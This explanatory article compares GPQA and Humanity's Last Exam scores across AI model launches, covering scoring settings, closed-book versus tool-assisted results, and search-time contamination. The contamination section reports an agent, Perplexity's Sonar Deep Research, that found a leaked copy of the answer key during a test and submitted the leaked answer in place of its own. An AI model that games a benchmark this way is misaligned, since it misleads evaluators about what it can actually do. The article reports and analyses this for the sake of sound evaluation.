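# Comparing GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam Scores Across AI Model Launches

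## The two tests and the settings behind a score

GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) are two sets of expert-written questions that AI companies and outside evaluators use to measure what language models know and how well they reason. Most of the questions require graduate-level knowledge of an academic subject, and all have short answers that a program can mark. In recent years, most launch posts (the blog posts, model cards and system cards that announce new models) have quoted a score on at least one of them, usually as a bare percentage. That percentage depends on both the model and how the company ran the test, which varies considerably between companies.

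### GPQA

GPQA stands for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A". David Rein, Betty Li Hou, Asa Cooper Stickland and colleagues published the test in November 2023, according to MLCommons' *GPQA Diamond*. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. People with PhD-level training in a question's subject get about 65% right, according to Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the documentation for an open-source test program that the UK government hosts.

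Launch posts usually report GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. According to *GPQA Diamond* by the evaluation company Vals AI, a question qualified if the experts who checked it answered correctly and no more than one of three non-experts did. Neither condition involves a language model. The first removes questions with wrong or ambiguous answer keys, and the second removes easy questions.

One of the published questions concerns two quantum states with lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. Which energy difference would allow the two levels to be clearly separated: 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹¹ electronvolts? Under the uncertainty principle, the energy of a state with lifetime τ is spread over a width of roughly ħ/τ, where ħ, the reduced Planck constant, is about 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ electronvolt-seconds. The width is about 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts for the shorter-lived state and a tenth of that for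 the other. Only 10⁻⁴ is larger than these widths. The calculation takes one line, but a person who doesn't know the relation can only guess.

Random guessing among four options scores 25% on average, so the useful part of the scale starts there. If a model answers a share *k* of the questions correctly without guessing and picks at random on the rest, its expected score is *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, which gives *k* = (*s* − 0.25)/0.75. A score of 50% corresponds to answering a third of the questions without guessing, and 95% to about 93%. This is a rough guide, since a model can often rule out an option or two even when it can't identify the correct one.

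Rein and colleagues wanted GPQA to support research on scalable oversight, as Belshaw notes in *GPQA is difficult enough to be useful for scalable oversight research*, rather than to rank products. Scalable oversight is the problem of checking the output of AI systems that know more than the people who check them. An experiment on it needs a supervisor who cannot tell whether an answer is right and an experimenter who can. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), which Rein lists beside GPQA on his Hugging Face profile, two debaters who could read a passage argued for different answers to a hard question about it, and a judge who could not read the passage chose between them. The debates helped the judges find the true answer. GPQA creates a similar gap without hiding anything, because non-experts can read the whole question but lack the training to answer it. Most people could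 not use their own knowledge to check a model that scores 95% on such questions, which is the situation the research was meant for.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, and the data company Scale AI released HLE in January 2025. Leading models had by then passed 90% on MMLU, the broad multiple-choice test that had long been the standard benchmark, so MMLU did little to separate them. Phan, Gatti and colleagues first announced HLE with 3,000 questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). The organisers settled on 2,500 that April, after removing faulty questions and some that a web search could easily answer. *Nature* published the peer-reviewed account, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, in 2026.

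Nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions wrote the questions for Humanity's Last Exam, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. They competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper. Mathematics accounts for 41% of the set, and about 14% of the questions depend on an image. Multiple-choice questions with five or more options make up 24%, and the rest are exact-match questions, where the model must write the answer itself.

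One published ecology example concerns the small oval bone on each side of a hummingbird's tail, embedded in the sheet of tendon where a tail-lowering muscle attaches. The test-taker must say how many paired tendons this bone supports. The answer is a single number, with no options to choose from, and it is hard to work out without knowing hummingbird anatomy. Other samples include a Palmyrene tombstone inscription to translate and a counting problem in category theory.

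The submission system first tested every question on the leading models of the time: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview if the question had no image. An exact-match question went forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could go forward if one model got it right, because that model might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

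The questions then went through two rounds of human review. In the first, one to three reviewers with graduate degrees in the field scored each question against a rubric and helped its author improve it. In the second, organisers and expert reviewers picked the final set. The reviewers did not have to verify every solution in full, so some wrong answers got in. The organisers later had students from leading American universities solve samples of 200 questions, and from these audits they estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers.

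The model filter makes the early scores hard to interpret. In the *Nature* table GPT-4o has 2.7% and o1 has 8.0%, but both models were part of the filter, which kept an exact-match question only if they got it wrong. Their later scores came largely from noise, since a model does not give the same answer every time. Blind guessing on the multiple-choice questions would score up to 4.8% (a fifth of 24%), more than GPT-4o's score. The organisers warn that small changes near zero mean little. The filter also favours models that were not part of it, because nobody removed the questions those models could answer.

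The organisers also kept back a private set of questions. If a model does much better on the public questions than on comparable private ones, its training probably included the public ones, whether or not its maker intended this. Scale AI's leaderboard (Scale Labs, *Humanity's Last Exam*) gives no results on the private set, so outsiders can't yet make this comparison.

### Why launch posts quote them

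Both tests are hard, cheap to run and easy to mark, and each gives a single score that readers can compare with last year's. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, chose GPQA Diamond as one of the first two tests on its public results hub, describing it as a higher-quality and challenging part of GPQA. When GPQA scores were nearing the maximum, HLE offered a test on which models still had plenty of room to improve. Companies presumably also report these scores out of habit, since a missing score looks suspicious once every rival has published one, though they don't give this as a reason.

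At the end of 2026, models have almost no room left to improve on GPQA Diamond. Vals AI, which no longer runs the test on new models, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first at 95.45%, or about nine wrong answers out of 198. On HLE, the best model on the Scale Labs board in late November scored 54.8%, give or take two points, and no other model had reached 47%. Phan and colleagues had thought it plausible that models would pass 50% on HLE by the end of 2025.

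Some evaluators and companies have started to rely less on GPQA and HLE. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of Artificial Analysis, another independent evaluator, lists both tests under "Legacy Evaluations", although a variant called HLE-Diamond counts towards the current index. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) names nine benchmarks from OpenAI's launch charts for GPT-6.2, none of which is GPQA or HLE.

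A self-reported score is one that the model's maker publishes. Epoch AI takes these scores from release papers, blog posts and model documentation and compares them with its own runs. An independent rerun is a score from an outside evaluator who ran the test. These terms distinguish scores by who ran the test, but two outside evaluators can still run it in different ways.

### The six settings

GPT-5.1, for example, scored 86.6% on GPQA Diamond at Vals AI but 65.2% on the same 198 questions at Inspect Evals. The sample prompt in the Inspect documentation limits the reply to a single letter, while Vals AI has the model reason step by step first. GPT-5.1 also finished the Inspect test in about two minutes, compared with 70 for Gemini 3 Pro, so it probably did very little thinking before it answered. Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.9% on the Inspect test and 91.7% at Vals AI, so a general fault in either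 test program is unlikely. The published figures don't show how much of GPT-5.1's 21-point gap comes from the prompt and how much from the thinking.

A score therefore depends on the model and six settings: the question set, the tools, the number of answers and how they are combined, the reasoning effort, the prompt, and the grader.

"GPQA" can mean all 448 questions or the 198 in Diamond, and "HLE" can mean all 2,500 questions or only the text-only subset, which is roughly 86% of them. DeepSeek R1 cannot process images, so its 8.5% in the *Nature* table covers only text questions. A GPQA result can also be a win rate rather than an accuracy. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) used the 448 questions as topics for debates between models, with Llama 4 Scout as both contestant and judge. Llama 4 Scout won 78% of its debates against Llama 3.1 8B, while Vals AI reports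 its accuracy on Diamond as 47%.

Tools change what the test measures. A closed-book score comes from a model with no search, code or other aids. A tool-assisted score comes from a model that could search the web, run code or both, so it partly reflects what the model can look up or compute.

The usual way to count answers is pass@1, the share of questions that a model gets right when it gives one answer to each. Models answer with some randomness, so evaluators often repeat the test and average. Liquid AI's *GPQA Diamond* makes five attempts at each of the 198 questions and reports the correct share of all 990; Inspect Evals makes four by default. With *k* attempts at each of *N* questions, and *c*ᵢ of them correct on question *i*,

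pass@1 = (1/*N*) × Σ (*c*ᵢ/*k*).

Averaging of this kind steadies the estimate without raising its expected value, but combining the answers can raise it. If a model gets a question right in three of five attempts, the question adds 0.6 to the pass@1 tally. It adds a full point under a majority vote, where only the most frequent answer counts, and under pass@5, where one correct attempt in five is enough. The choice of scoring rule matters even for very strong models. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of elementary tasks, the top five models reached 96% to 98% on pass@1 but averaged only 85.8% on a stricter count that requires consistent success on closely related prompts.

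Reasoning effort controls how much a model may think before it answers. Vals AI lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 85.9% on Diamond with thinking and 79.6% without. On HLE, the *Nature* article shows accuracy rising with output length up to about 16,000 tokens (word fragments) and then falling. The analysis sorts answers by length, and models may well write most on the questions they find hardest, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that extra thinking does harm. The mode labels may also be unreliable. Vals AI lists a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash at 81.6% in "nonthinking" mode and 76.5% in "thinking" mode, and the two used almost the same number of tokens.

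The prompt is the text that surrounds the question. Vals AI uses one version with only the question and another that puts five worked examples before it. The prompt also includes the answer options, and their order varies. The right answer to the question about quantum states is C in one Vals AI prompt, D in the other and A in the Inspect prompt. The standard HLE prompt requires an explanation, an answer and a confidence level from 0% to 100%. The confidence level is used to calculate a second measure, calibration error, which is large when a model states high confidence in wrong answers.

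The last setting is the grader, the program or language model that decides whether an answer matches the reference answer. For GPQA, a simple pattern search for the chosen letter is enough. HLE's exact-match answers can take several equivalent forms, such as a fraction and a decimal, so the organisers use a language model, o3-mini, to compare them. Scale Labs acknowledge that a different grader could change some borderline verdicts, and ask evaluators to document which grader they use.

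Two scores are comparable only if all six settings match or the effect of any mismatch is known. Suppose, in an invented example, that Company A reports 44% on HLE, closed-book, on all 2,500 questions, while Company B reports 52% with web search on the text-only subset. The other four settings match. B's 8-point lead reflects the effects of search and the smaller question set as well as any difference between the models. Suppose leaving out the image questions adds 1 point to B's score. If search adds another 10, B's model would have scored 41% under A's settings, 3 points behind A's model. If search adds only 4, it would have scored 47%, 3 points ahead. These estimates are approximate because search may help more on some kinds of question than on others, so the two effects may not simply add. Company B could settle this by rerunning its model closed-book on all 2,500 questions.

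## Closed-book, tool-assisted and deep-research scores

OpenAI and Anthropic have each measured how much tools add to an HLE score by running the same model on the same questions with and without tools. Tools added between 7 and 13 points. A table that mixes closed-book and tool-assisted scores can therefore make a model look far ahead of its equals, and one of the first launch tables to include HLE mixed them.

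### One question under five conditions

"With tools" covers several arrangements, which are easiest to tell apart on a single question. The example below is invented and probably easier than most of HLE, but both search and code can help answer it. "The mineral carpathite consists almost entirely of one hydrocarbon. How many ways are there to place the double bonds in a molecule of that hydrocarbon so that every carbon atom has exactly one?" The hydrocarbon is coronene, whose 24 carbon atoms form seven fused hexagons, and the answer is 20.

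In a closed-book test, the model has to recall that carpathite is coronene and how coronene's hexagons join, then count the arrangements one by one, which is easy to get wrong. If it mistakes carpathite for another mineral, it has no source to check against.

With code only, the model can write a program, run it and read the output. Coronene has 30 carbon–carbon bonds, and each valid arrangement consists of 12 of them, no two sharing an atom. A short Python program can find all 20 arrangements in well under a second. But the program has to start from the right molecule, and code can't identify a mineral from its name.

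A model with only search should be able to identify carpathite as coronene in one query. It can then do the count itself or look for a page that gives it, which may exist because coronene is well studied. If it finds one, it gets the mark without doing any of the chemistry.

With search and code, the model can do both steps. It looks up the mineral, copies the molecule's structure from a chemical database, runs the count and compares the result with any published figure. This combination is roughly what OpenAI and Anthropic mean by "with tools" on HLE. Anthropic also lets the model fetch whole pages and write programs that call the search tools, so one script can run many searches and keep only the relevant results.

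A deep-research agent has the same kinds of tools, plus the training and time to take many more steps. It plans its searches, reads long documents, follows up references and starts again when a line of enquiry fails. This helps little on the carpathite question. It could matter on the real HLE question about the hummingbird's tail bone, because the answer may be in a single anatomical study that the first few queries miss. Code is probably useless there. Such an agent differs from an ordinary model with search in degree. In its HLE run with tools, Claude Opus 5 could use up to a million tokens on a question, the length of several novels.

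How much a tool helps depends on what the model can't do without it. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports 90.8% without tools and 91.3% with them on ArXivMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems that the model could nearly always solve by reasoning alone. On Chartography, which tests the reading of specialised charts, letting the model crop and analyse the image raised its score from 29.6% to 83.0%. HLE has many kinds of questions, and both companies turn on search and code together, so their scores don't show how much each tool contributes.

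### The gap within one model

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (OpenAI, 2025) reports a closed-book HLE score of 24.8%. The launch chart, as transcribed in *GPT-5* (Stark, 2025), also lists a score of 35.2% with Python and web search. On the same chart, GPT-5 pro, a variant that spends more computation on each question, scored 30.7% without tools and 42.0% with them.

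Stark's transcription scrambles the rows for some other systems, so it needs checking. Wizwand's online leaderboard, *Autonomous Agent Problem Solving on Humanity's Last Exam*, also lists 35.2% for GPT-5, but the 30.7% depends on the transcription. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports 42% for GPT-5 pro, just behind the roughly 44% of Grok 4 Heavy, which runs agents in parallel.

Anthropic's system cards give scores both without and with tools. Anthropic measured Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected partners in spring 2026, at 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. The system card for Claude Opus 5, from that summer, lists 56.3% and 64.7%, and gives both scores for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. For the older Claude Opus 4.6, the Hacker News user be7a lists 40.0% and 53.1% in *System Card*.

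| Model | No tools | With tools | Gap (points) | Share of wrong answers recovered | Tools and budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.8% | 35.2% | 10.4 | 14% | Search and Python; no token limit stated |
| GPT-5 pro | 30.7% | 42.0% | 11.3 | 16% | Search and Python; no token limit stated |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0% | 53.1% | 13.1 | 22% | Not given with the scores |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% | Search, page fetching and code; 3 million tokens, with compaction |
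| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 | 16% | Not given with the scores |
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.5% | 63.9% | 7.4 | 17% | Not given with the scores |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.3% | 64.7% | 8.4 | 19% | Search, page fetching and code; 1 million tokens, no compaction |

Every 50,000 tokens, the system condensed Mythos Preview's work so far into a shorter text, a step Anthropic calls context compaction. The model could continue this way up to three million tokens in total, but never had them all in view at once. Opus 5 reached the same score with a third of the token limit and no compaction. A model may use far fewer tokens than its limit allows. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Mythos Preview also had a limit of three million tokens but used about 226,000 per task.

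In percentage points, the gap has narrowed since 2025. It was 10.4 and 11.3 points for the two versions of GPT-5 and 13.1 for Opus 4.6, and it lies between 7.4 and 8.4 for the four later Claude models. Much of this is arithmetic. If a model answers a share *c* of the questions closed-book, and tools recover a share *r* of the ones it got wrong, then

gap = (1 − *c*) × *r*.

As *c* rises, fewer wrong answers remain for the tools to fix, so the gap shrinks even if *r* doesn't change. With *r* fixed at 17%, a model that scores 25% closed-book gains about 13 points from tools, and one that scores 56% gains about 7.5.

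Measured *r* ranges from 14% to 22% and shows no decline. GPT-5 has the lowest value and Opus 5 the second highest, so tools now fix at least as large a share of a model's failures as they did in 2025. The share may even have increased, because faulty answers in HLE can lower the measured value. If models miss the estimated 15.4% of questions with disputed answers, with or without tools, *r* on the remaining questions is about 17% for GPT-5 and 30% for Opus 5. That assumption is crude, since a model can make the same mistake as the question's author, but some correction in this direction seems right.

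There are two reasons for caution about the trend. First, the 2025 figures come from OpenAI and the 2026 figures from Anthropic, and the two companies' search tools differ. Within Anthropic's series, the narrowing depends on a single figure, the one for Opus 4.6. Second, *r* is a net figure, because a misleading web page can turn a correct closed-book answer into a wrong one. The newest launches may not help settle this, because the benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives HLE scores only with tools.

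### How deep research reached 26.6%

OpenAI launched deep research, an agent inside ChatGPT, on 2 February 2025, less than two weeks after the release of HLE. Given a request, the agent spends 5 to 30 minutes searching the web, reading text, images and PDFs, and running Python before it writes a report with citations. It ran on a version of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had not yet released. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), the company trained this version on hard browsing and reasoning tasks by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and reward. The model learned to plan a series of steps and to backtrack in response to what it found.

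The model behind deep research scored 26.6% on HLE. OpenAI attributed the result partly to the model's habit of looking up specialised information when it needed it, and found the largest gains over its earlier model o1 in chemistry, in the humanities and social sciences, and in mathematics. The launch table had eight other rows:

| Model | HLE score | Condition in OpenAI's footnotes |
|---|---|---|
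| GPT-4o | 3.3% | |
| Grok-2 | 3.8% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.3% | |
| Gemini Thinking | 6.2% | |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.1% | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.4% | Text-only subset |
| OpenAI o3-mini (medium) | 10.5% | Text-only subset |
| OpenAI o3-mini (high) | 13.0% | Text-only subset |
| OpenAI deep research | 26.6% | Browsing and Python |

Only deep research had tools. OpenAI disclosed this in a footnote below a single ranked column, but much of the coverage left it out. *OpenAI's deep research can complete 26% of Humanity's Last Exam* (McKenna, 2025) gives the score in its headline without mentioning the tools. TechRadar's *OpenAI's Deep Research smashes records for the world's hardest AI exam* announced "a 183% improvement in less than two weeks". That percentage matches the increase from DeepSeek-R1's 9.4% to deep research's 26.6%, a comparison that involves a different company's model, a smaller set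 of questions and the addition of a web browser. The newsletter Data Phoenix did point out the mismatch and called the comparison "somewhat unfair".

The table had no row for o3 without tools, so it could not show how much tools improved the model, although Data Phoenix also suggested that it gave a sense of this. Six months later, OpenAI listed o3 at 20.2% closed-book beside the GPT-5 scores. Deep research led o1 by 17.5 points. On these figures, about 11 of those points came from the move from o1 to o3, and about 6 from browsing, Python and the training in how to use them.

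This split is rough because the August o3 and deep research used different versions of o3, and OpenAI tested the August o3 on a later edition of HLE. The earlier edition contained easily searched questions that the organisers later removed. Deep research may have gained marks on them, which would slightly inflate its 26.6% score. OpenAI also mentions blocked websites for GAIA, another test in the same post, but not for HLE.

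Deep-research agents improved quickly after that. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which had a visual browser, a text browser and a terminal for running code. It scored 41.6% on HLE with one attempt per question, according to *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025). A month later, GPT-5 scored lower, at 35.2%, with search and Python, so an agent's tools and training can matter more than having a newer model.

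Much smaller models also do well with tools. Wizwand lists Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B, a research agent with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), at 32.9%. GPT-5 scores about two points higher when it also uses tools. Comparing the agent's score with GPT-5's closed-book 24.8% could give the false impression that the smaller system knows more.

### Why tools add less on GPQA Diamond

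Comparable scores with and without tools are harder to find for GPQA Diamond. OpenAI reports 85.7% for GPT-5 without tools, and its *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) gives 88.4% for GPT-5 pro, also without tools. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview gives one score, 94.55%, and doesn't state whether the model had tools.

The aggregator AI Stats lists GPT-5 at 0.35 on HLE and 0.87 on GPQA Diamond, without stating whether either score was obtained with tools. The HLE number matches the tool-assisted score. The GPQA number is higher than OpenAI's closed-book 85.7%, so it probably comes from a run with tools too. If so, tools added between 1 and 2 points. This inference relies on a rounded number and is much weaker evidence than the HLE pairs.

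A gain of about that size is expected, given how few questions the models still get wrong. GPT-5 got 14.3% of GPQA Diamond wrong without tools. If tools fixed 14% of those answers, the same share as on HLE, its score would rise by 2 points. If Mythos Preview's 94.55% is a closed-book score, and tools fixed 18% of its wrong answers, as on HLE, the gain would be 1 point, or two questions out of 198, which would be hard to distinguish from chance.

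Question format also affects how much looking up an answer can raise a score. A blind guess on a multiple-choice GPQA question earns a quarter of a mark on average, so looking up the answer adds only three-quarters of a mark. It adds nearly a full mark on an exact-match HLE question, where a guess earns almost nothing.

The two benchmarks also differ in subject matter. Many GPQA questions resemble the one about the two quantum states, where a strong model has already learned the relation and only has to apply it. HLE also includes questions about Palmyrene inscriptions and hummingbird tendons. A model can reason well on such questions and still fail because it lacks one fact, and search is best at fixing that kind of failure.

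### Should the exam be closed-book?

People who want HLE to be closed-book argue that an exam no longer tests knowledge when the candidate can look up the answers. OpenAI has applied similar reasoning to other tests. Its small model o4-mini scored 92.7% without tools on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, and 99.5% when it could run Python. OpenAI warned readers not to compare the second score with those of models without tools, because a computer makes the AIME much easier. It attached a similar warning to GPT-5's AIME results, but the HLE table for deep research had none.

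Closed-book scores are also easier to reproduce. A tool-assisted score depends on the search engine, the list of blocked sites, the token budget and the state of the web on the day of the test. An outsider who repeats the test a year later, with a different search engine, may get a different score for the same model.

One argument for testing with tools is that people use the models with them. According to OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini have full access to tools in ChatGPT and were trained to decide when and how to use them. A closed-book test therefore leaves out a skill the models were trained for. It also doesn't isolate knowledge, since a model can reach many answers by reasoning. HLE's organisers removed easily searched questions, which suggests that they wanted the exam to stay hard for someone with a browser.

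The tool-assisted score is more useful to a buyer who will give the model web access. GPT-5 with tools scored 4.5 points higher than GPT-5 pro without them, so on questions like these, turning on search may help more than paying for the bigger variant. The cost of reaching a score also matters. Anthropic ran Opus 5 at its maximum effort setting for the headline figures, and its card plots HLE accuracy against average cost per question, which is closer to the choice a customer faces. The closed-book score is more useful to a hospital or law firm that keeps its model off the internet.

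A forecaster needs scores from the same condition at both ends of a trend. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to Opus 5 in the summer of 2026, the closed-book score rose by 31.5 points and the tool-assisted score by 29.5. Comparing GPT-5's closed-book score with Opus 5's tool-assisted one gives a rise of 39.9 points, about a third too much. The closed-book series is better for predicting how fast the models themselves improve, because changes in search engines and budgets don't affect it. However, it is hard to continue when companies publish only tool-assisted scores.

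Safety assessors have to consider what someone could do with a model at its most capable. Someone who wants to misuse a model can usually give it a browser, so a closed-book test tends to understate the risk. OpenAI took this view when it ran extra safety tests on deep research's browsing, and it said ChatGPT agent's wider set of tools raised the agent's overall risk.

An assessor can still use the closed-book score to judge how much protection cutting off search would provide. GPT-5's closed-book score was 70% of its tool-assisted score, and Opus 5's is 87%. HLE doesn't test dangerous knowledge, but if the same pattern holds for dangerous questions, restricting a model's web access removes less of its ability than it did in 2025.

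## What "Google-proof" meant and what web search does to it

GPQA's full name includes "Google-proof", and HLE's organisers asked contributors for questions that a web search could not answer. Yet search and code together add 7 to 13 points to a model's HLE score. People use "Google-proof" to make three different claims, and whether this gain refutes the label depends on which claim they mean.

GPQA calls its questions "Google-proof" because skilled non-experts fail them even with web access, which is a claim about people. Humanity's Last Exam instead makes a claim about the questions themselves, that nobody can find the answers quickly by searching. Many readers also take "Google-proof" to mean that the questions and their answers are not online.

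A question can satisfy one of these claims and fail another. The formula for the two quantum states is on many web pages, but a person who never studied physics may not realise that it applies. The fact about the hummingbird's tail bone may be in a single old monograph, where an amateur could find it, but only with patience. Both questions become easy to look up once someone posts the test with its answer key.

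### Half an hour with a browser

GPQA tested its claim to be "Google-proof" on experts and non-experts. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses GPQA as test material, summarises the trials. The experts, who held PhDs in the relevant field or were working towards one, got 65% of the questions right. The non-experts, who were highly skilled but lacked that training, got 34% with unrestricted web access and an average of more than 30 minutes per question.

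These figures understate the gap in knowledge. After correction for guessing, the experts knew the answer to about 53% of the questions, while the non-experts knew the answer to about 12% after half an hour of searching.

The expert score is also reported as 74%. *Sanity Checks* attributes the difference to questions that the experts judged flawed in retrospect, while labindex, a reference site on AI benchmarks, attributes it instead to the experts' own clear mistakes, which they recognised afterwards. Non-experts score far lower under either explanation.

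labindex gives an expert accuracy of 81.3% on Diamond. This is puzzling, because a question was supposed to enter Diamond only if both experts answered it correctly, which would give 100%. Presumably Diamond also includes some questions that an expert answered incorrectly before recognizing the mistake.

A model's lead over humans depends on which human baseline is used. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* introduces the 198 Diamond questions with the 65% and 34% figures. Its top score, 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra, is 31 points above the 65% baseline but 15 points above the 81.3% baseline.

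Non-expert accuracy on Diamond is harder to interpret. It cannot exceed a third, because Diamond includes a question only if no more than one of three non-experts got it right. Three people guessing blindly would score 25% on all the questions but only 17% on those that pass this filter, because it removes the questions that two or more of them guessed correctly. A fresh group of non-experts would therefore probably do better on Diamond than the original group, and the overall 34% is the safer figure to quote.

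The trials date from 2023 at the latest, when a web search mostly returned a list of pages. A non-expert who searches today may see an AI-written answer above the results, so a repeat of the trial would partly measure the AI. The "Google-proof" claim was only about people. GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond around the time of GPQA's release, already higher than the non-experts scored with web access.

### How HLE's organisers looked for searchable questions

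HLE has no comparable trial with people. Its organisers relied on submission rules, reviewers and one audit with search models. The rules required original work or a non-trivial synthesis of published information, and allowed unpublished research. Reviewers had to score any question zero if they could find its answer on the web. However, Phan and colleagues did not expect them to fully verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes, so most probably didn't search for long either.

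The organisers claim only that the questions "cannot be quickly answered via internet retrieval", which leaves open whether a slower search could find the answers. Even a slow search should fail for some questions, because their writers drew on hands-on experiments that no page describes. But it can succeed for others, since when the organisers later had experts check some answers, one reviewer sometimes found a decades-old paper that the others had missed and that was essential to confirming the answer.

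The organisers audited the questions after HLE's release and announced the results on 3 April 2025. They tested the questions on small and large versions of GPT-4o with search, and on the Sonar models from Perplexity, an AI search company. A question counted as potentially searchable if a model answered it correctly with search and incorrectly without. People then reviewed each of these questions and removed the ones whose answers were easy to find online. According to Scale Labs, the organisers replaced some of the removed questions with others from a backup pool.

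Neither the paper nor the Scale Labs page gives the number of questions removed for this reason. Both report that models scored about the same before and after the removal, but this is weak evidence about searchability. If the organisers compared closed-book scores, as their published tables suggest, removing a few questions that models had missed would hardly change those scores.

The audit also depended on how well the search models of early 2025 could search. If the answer was on the first page of results, GPT-4o with search had a good chance of finding it. If the answer required six documents and a calculation, GPT-4o would probably fail, and the question would stay in HLE. Claude Opus 5, with up to a million tokens per question, may be able to answer it. So the audit supports only the claim that, as of April 2025, HLE had lost most of the questions that a quick search could answer.

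### How a test turns up in its own search results

An answer that no search could find on the day of a test's release may become easy to find later, because the test itself spreads across the web. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, gave this problem its name. The authors work at Scale AI, which co-organised HLE. If the invented question about carpathite had been part of HLE, the leak could happen like this:

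1. The organisers put the questions and answers on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets and models. The dataset is behind a gate, so a casual visitor can't read it.
2. Someone with access downloads the dataset and uploads a copy without the gate, perhaps by accident.
3. A search engine indexes the copy.
4. An agent taking the test searches for the question's own wording. Few other pages contain "carpathite" and "double bonds" together, so the copy ranks high.
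5. The agent opens the page, finds the question with "20" beside it, and answers 20. The grader marks it correct.

The logs that Han and colleagues collected include a case close to the last step. Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research worked out a wrong answer to an HLE question, then found the reference answer in an ungated copy on Hugging Face and submitted that instead.

By their definition, a clue counts as contamination only if it comes from the test itself. A mineral database that identifies carpathite as coronene is a fair source, even though it gives away half the question, but a copy of the exam is not. In the more familiar kind of contamination, a model learns the answers during training, which can raise closed-book scores as well. Search-time contamination affects only scores obtained with search, and an evaluator who keeps the logs can see which pages the agent retrieved.

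### What the Hugging Face copies were worth

Han and colleagues ran three Perplexity agents (Sonar Pro, Sonar Reasoning Pro and Sonar Deep Research) on HLE, on GPQA and on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. They accessed the agents between mid-May and mid-June 2025, after the searchability audit. For each question, they checked whether the agent had retrieved a Hugging Face page whose address contained the test's name.

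On HLE, this happened for 80 to 86 questions per agent, or about 3.4%. On GPQA, where each agent answered all 448 questions four times, the share ranged from 1.9% of attempts for Sonar Reasoning Pro to 4.2% for Sonar Deep Research. On SimpleQA, it was about 1%.

The agents did better on the affected HLE questions than on the rest, by more than 10 points for Sonar Pro and 20 points for Sonar Deep Research. The affected questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues ran them again with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the copies added about half a point to the overall HLE score (3.4% of 15). Even if every affected answer had depended on a copy, the gain could not have exceeded 3.4 points.

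Half a point is small compared with a tool gap of 7 points or more, but it can still affect a ranking. Han and colleagues mention that only 2.2 points separated OpenAI's o3 from its o4-mini on HLE.

The count is rough. The check looks for the letters "hle" anywhere in a Hugging Face address, so it would flag a dataset with "athletes" in its address and miss a copy of the exam called "humanitys-last-exam". It also misses leaks on other sites, as Han and colleagues acknowledge.

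They also tried agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link. They suspect those companies' retrieval tools could not read the site's dataset previews. The 3.4% therefore does not apply to the scores in OpenAI's or Anthropic's launch posts, and a better page reader could leave those agents more exposed to the site's datasets than they were in 2025.

In the same study, turning on search roughly tripled Sonar Deep Research's HLE score. When Han and colleagues limited the search to pages from before HLE's release, when no copy of the test could have been online, the agents still scored well above their results without search. So ordinary web pages already contained useful material for many HLE questions, and a Perplexity agent could still use it after an audit that had used Perplexity models.

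Scores were lower with the date limit than with unrestricted search, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research. This hints at further leaks on pages published since the release, such as blogs and papers that reproduce questions. But the date filter depends on Perplexity's information about each page, and it can miss pages or wrongly exclude them.

On GPQA, by contrast, accuracy barely changed whether the agents had full search, no search, only Hugging Face or everything except Hugging Face. The agents were no more accurate on questions where they retrieved a copy of GPQA than on the others, although the rerun with Hugging Face blocked suggested some benefit for Sonar Deep Research. Han and colleagues conclude that the models could solve most GPQA questions without looking anything up. OpenAI's scores for GPT-5 also suggest that tools have little effect on GPQA accuracy.

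### Three leaked answers out of 149

An address that contains "hle" doesn't show that the agent saw the answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, tried to measure what the agent actually read. They separate three types of leak:

- **Benchmark metadata leakage:** the search results include a link that appears to lead to the test or to a site that hosts exam questions. The agent may never open it.
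- **Question-context leakage:** a retrieved page contains the question's wording, or the passage behind it, but not the answer.
- **Explicit answer leakage:** a retrieved page contains both the question and its correct answer.

They detect suspicious links by matching web addresses against a list of patterns. For question context, they measure the longest stretch of text that the page and the question share. For explicit answers, a language model (DeepSeek V4 Pro) reads the retrieved text and reports a leak only if the question appears word for word with the correct answer attached.

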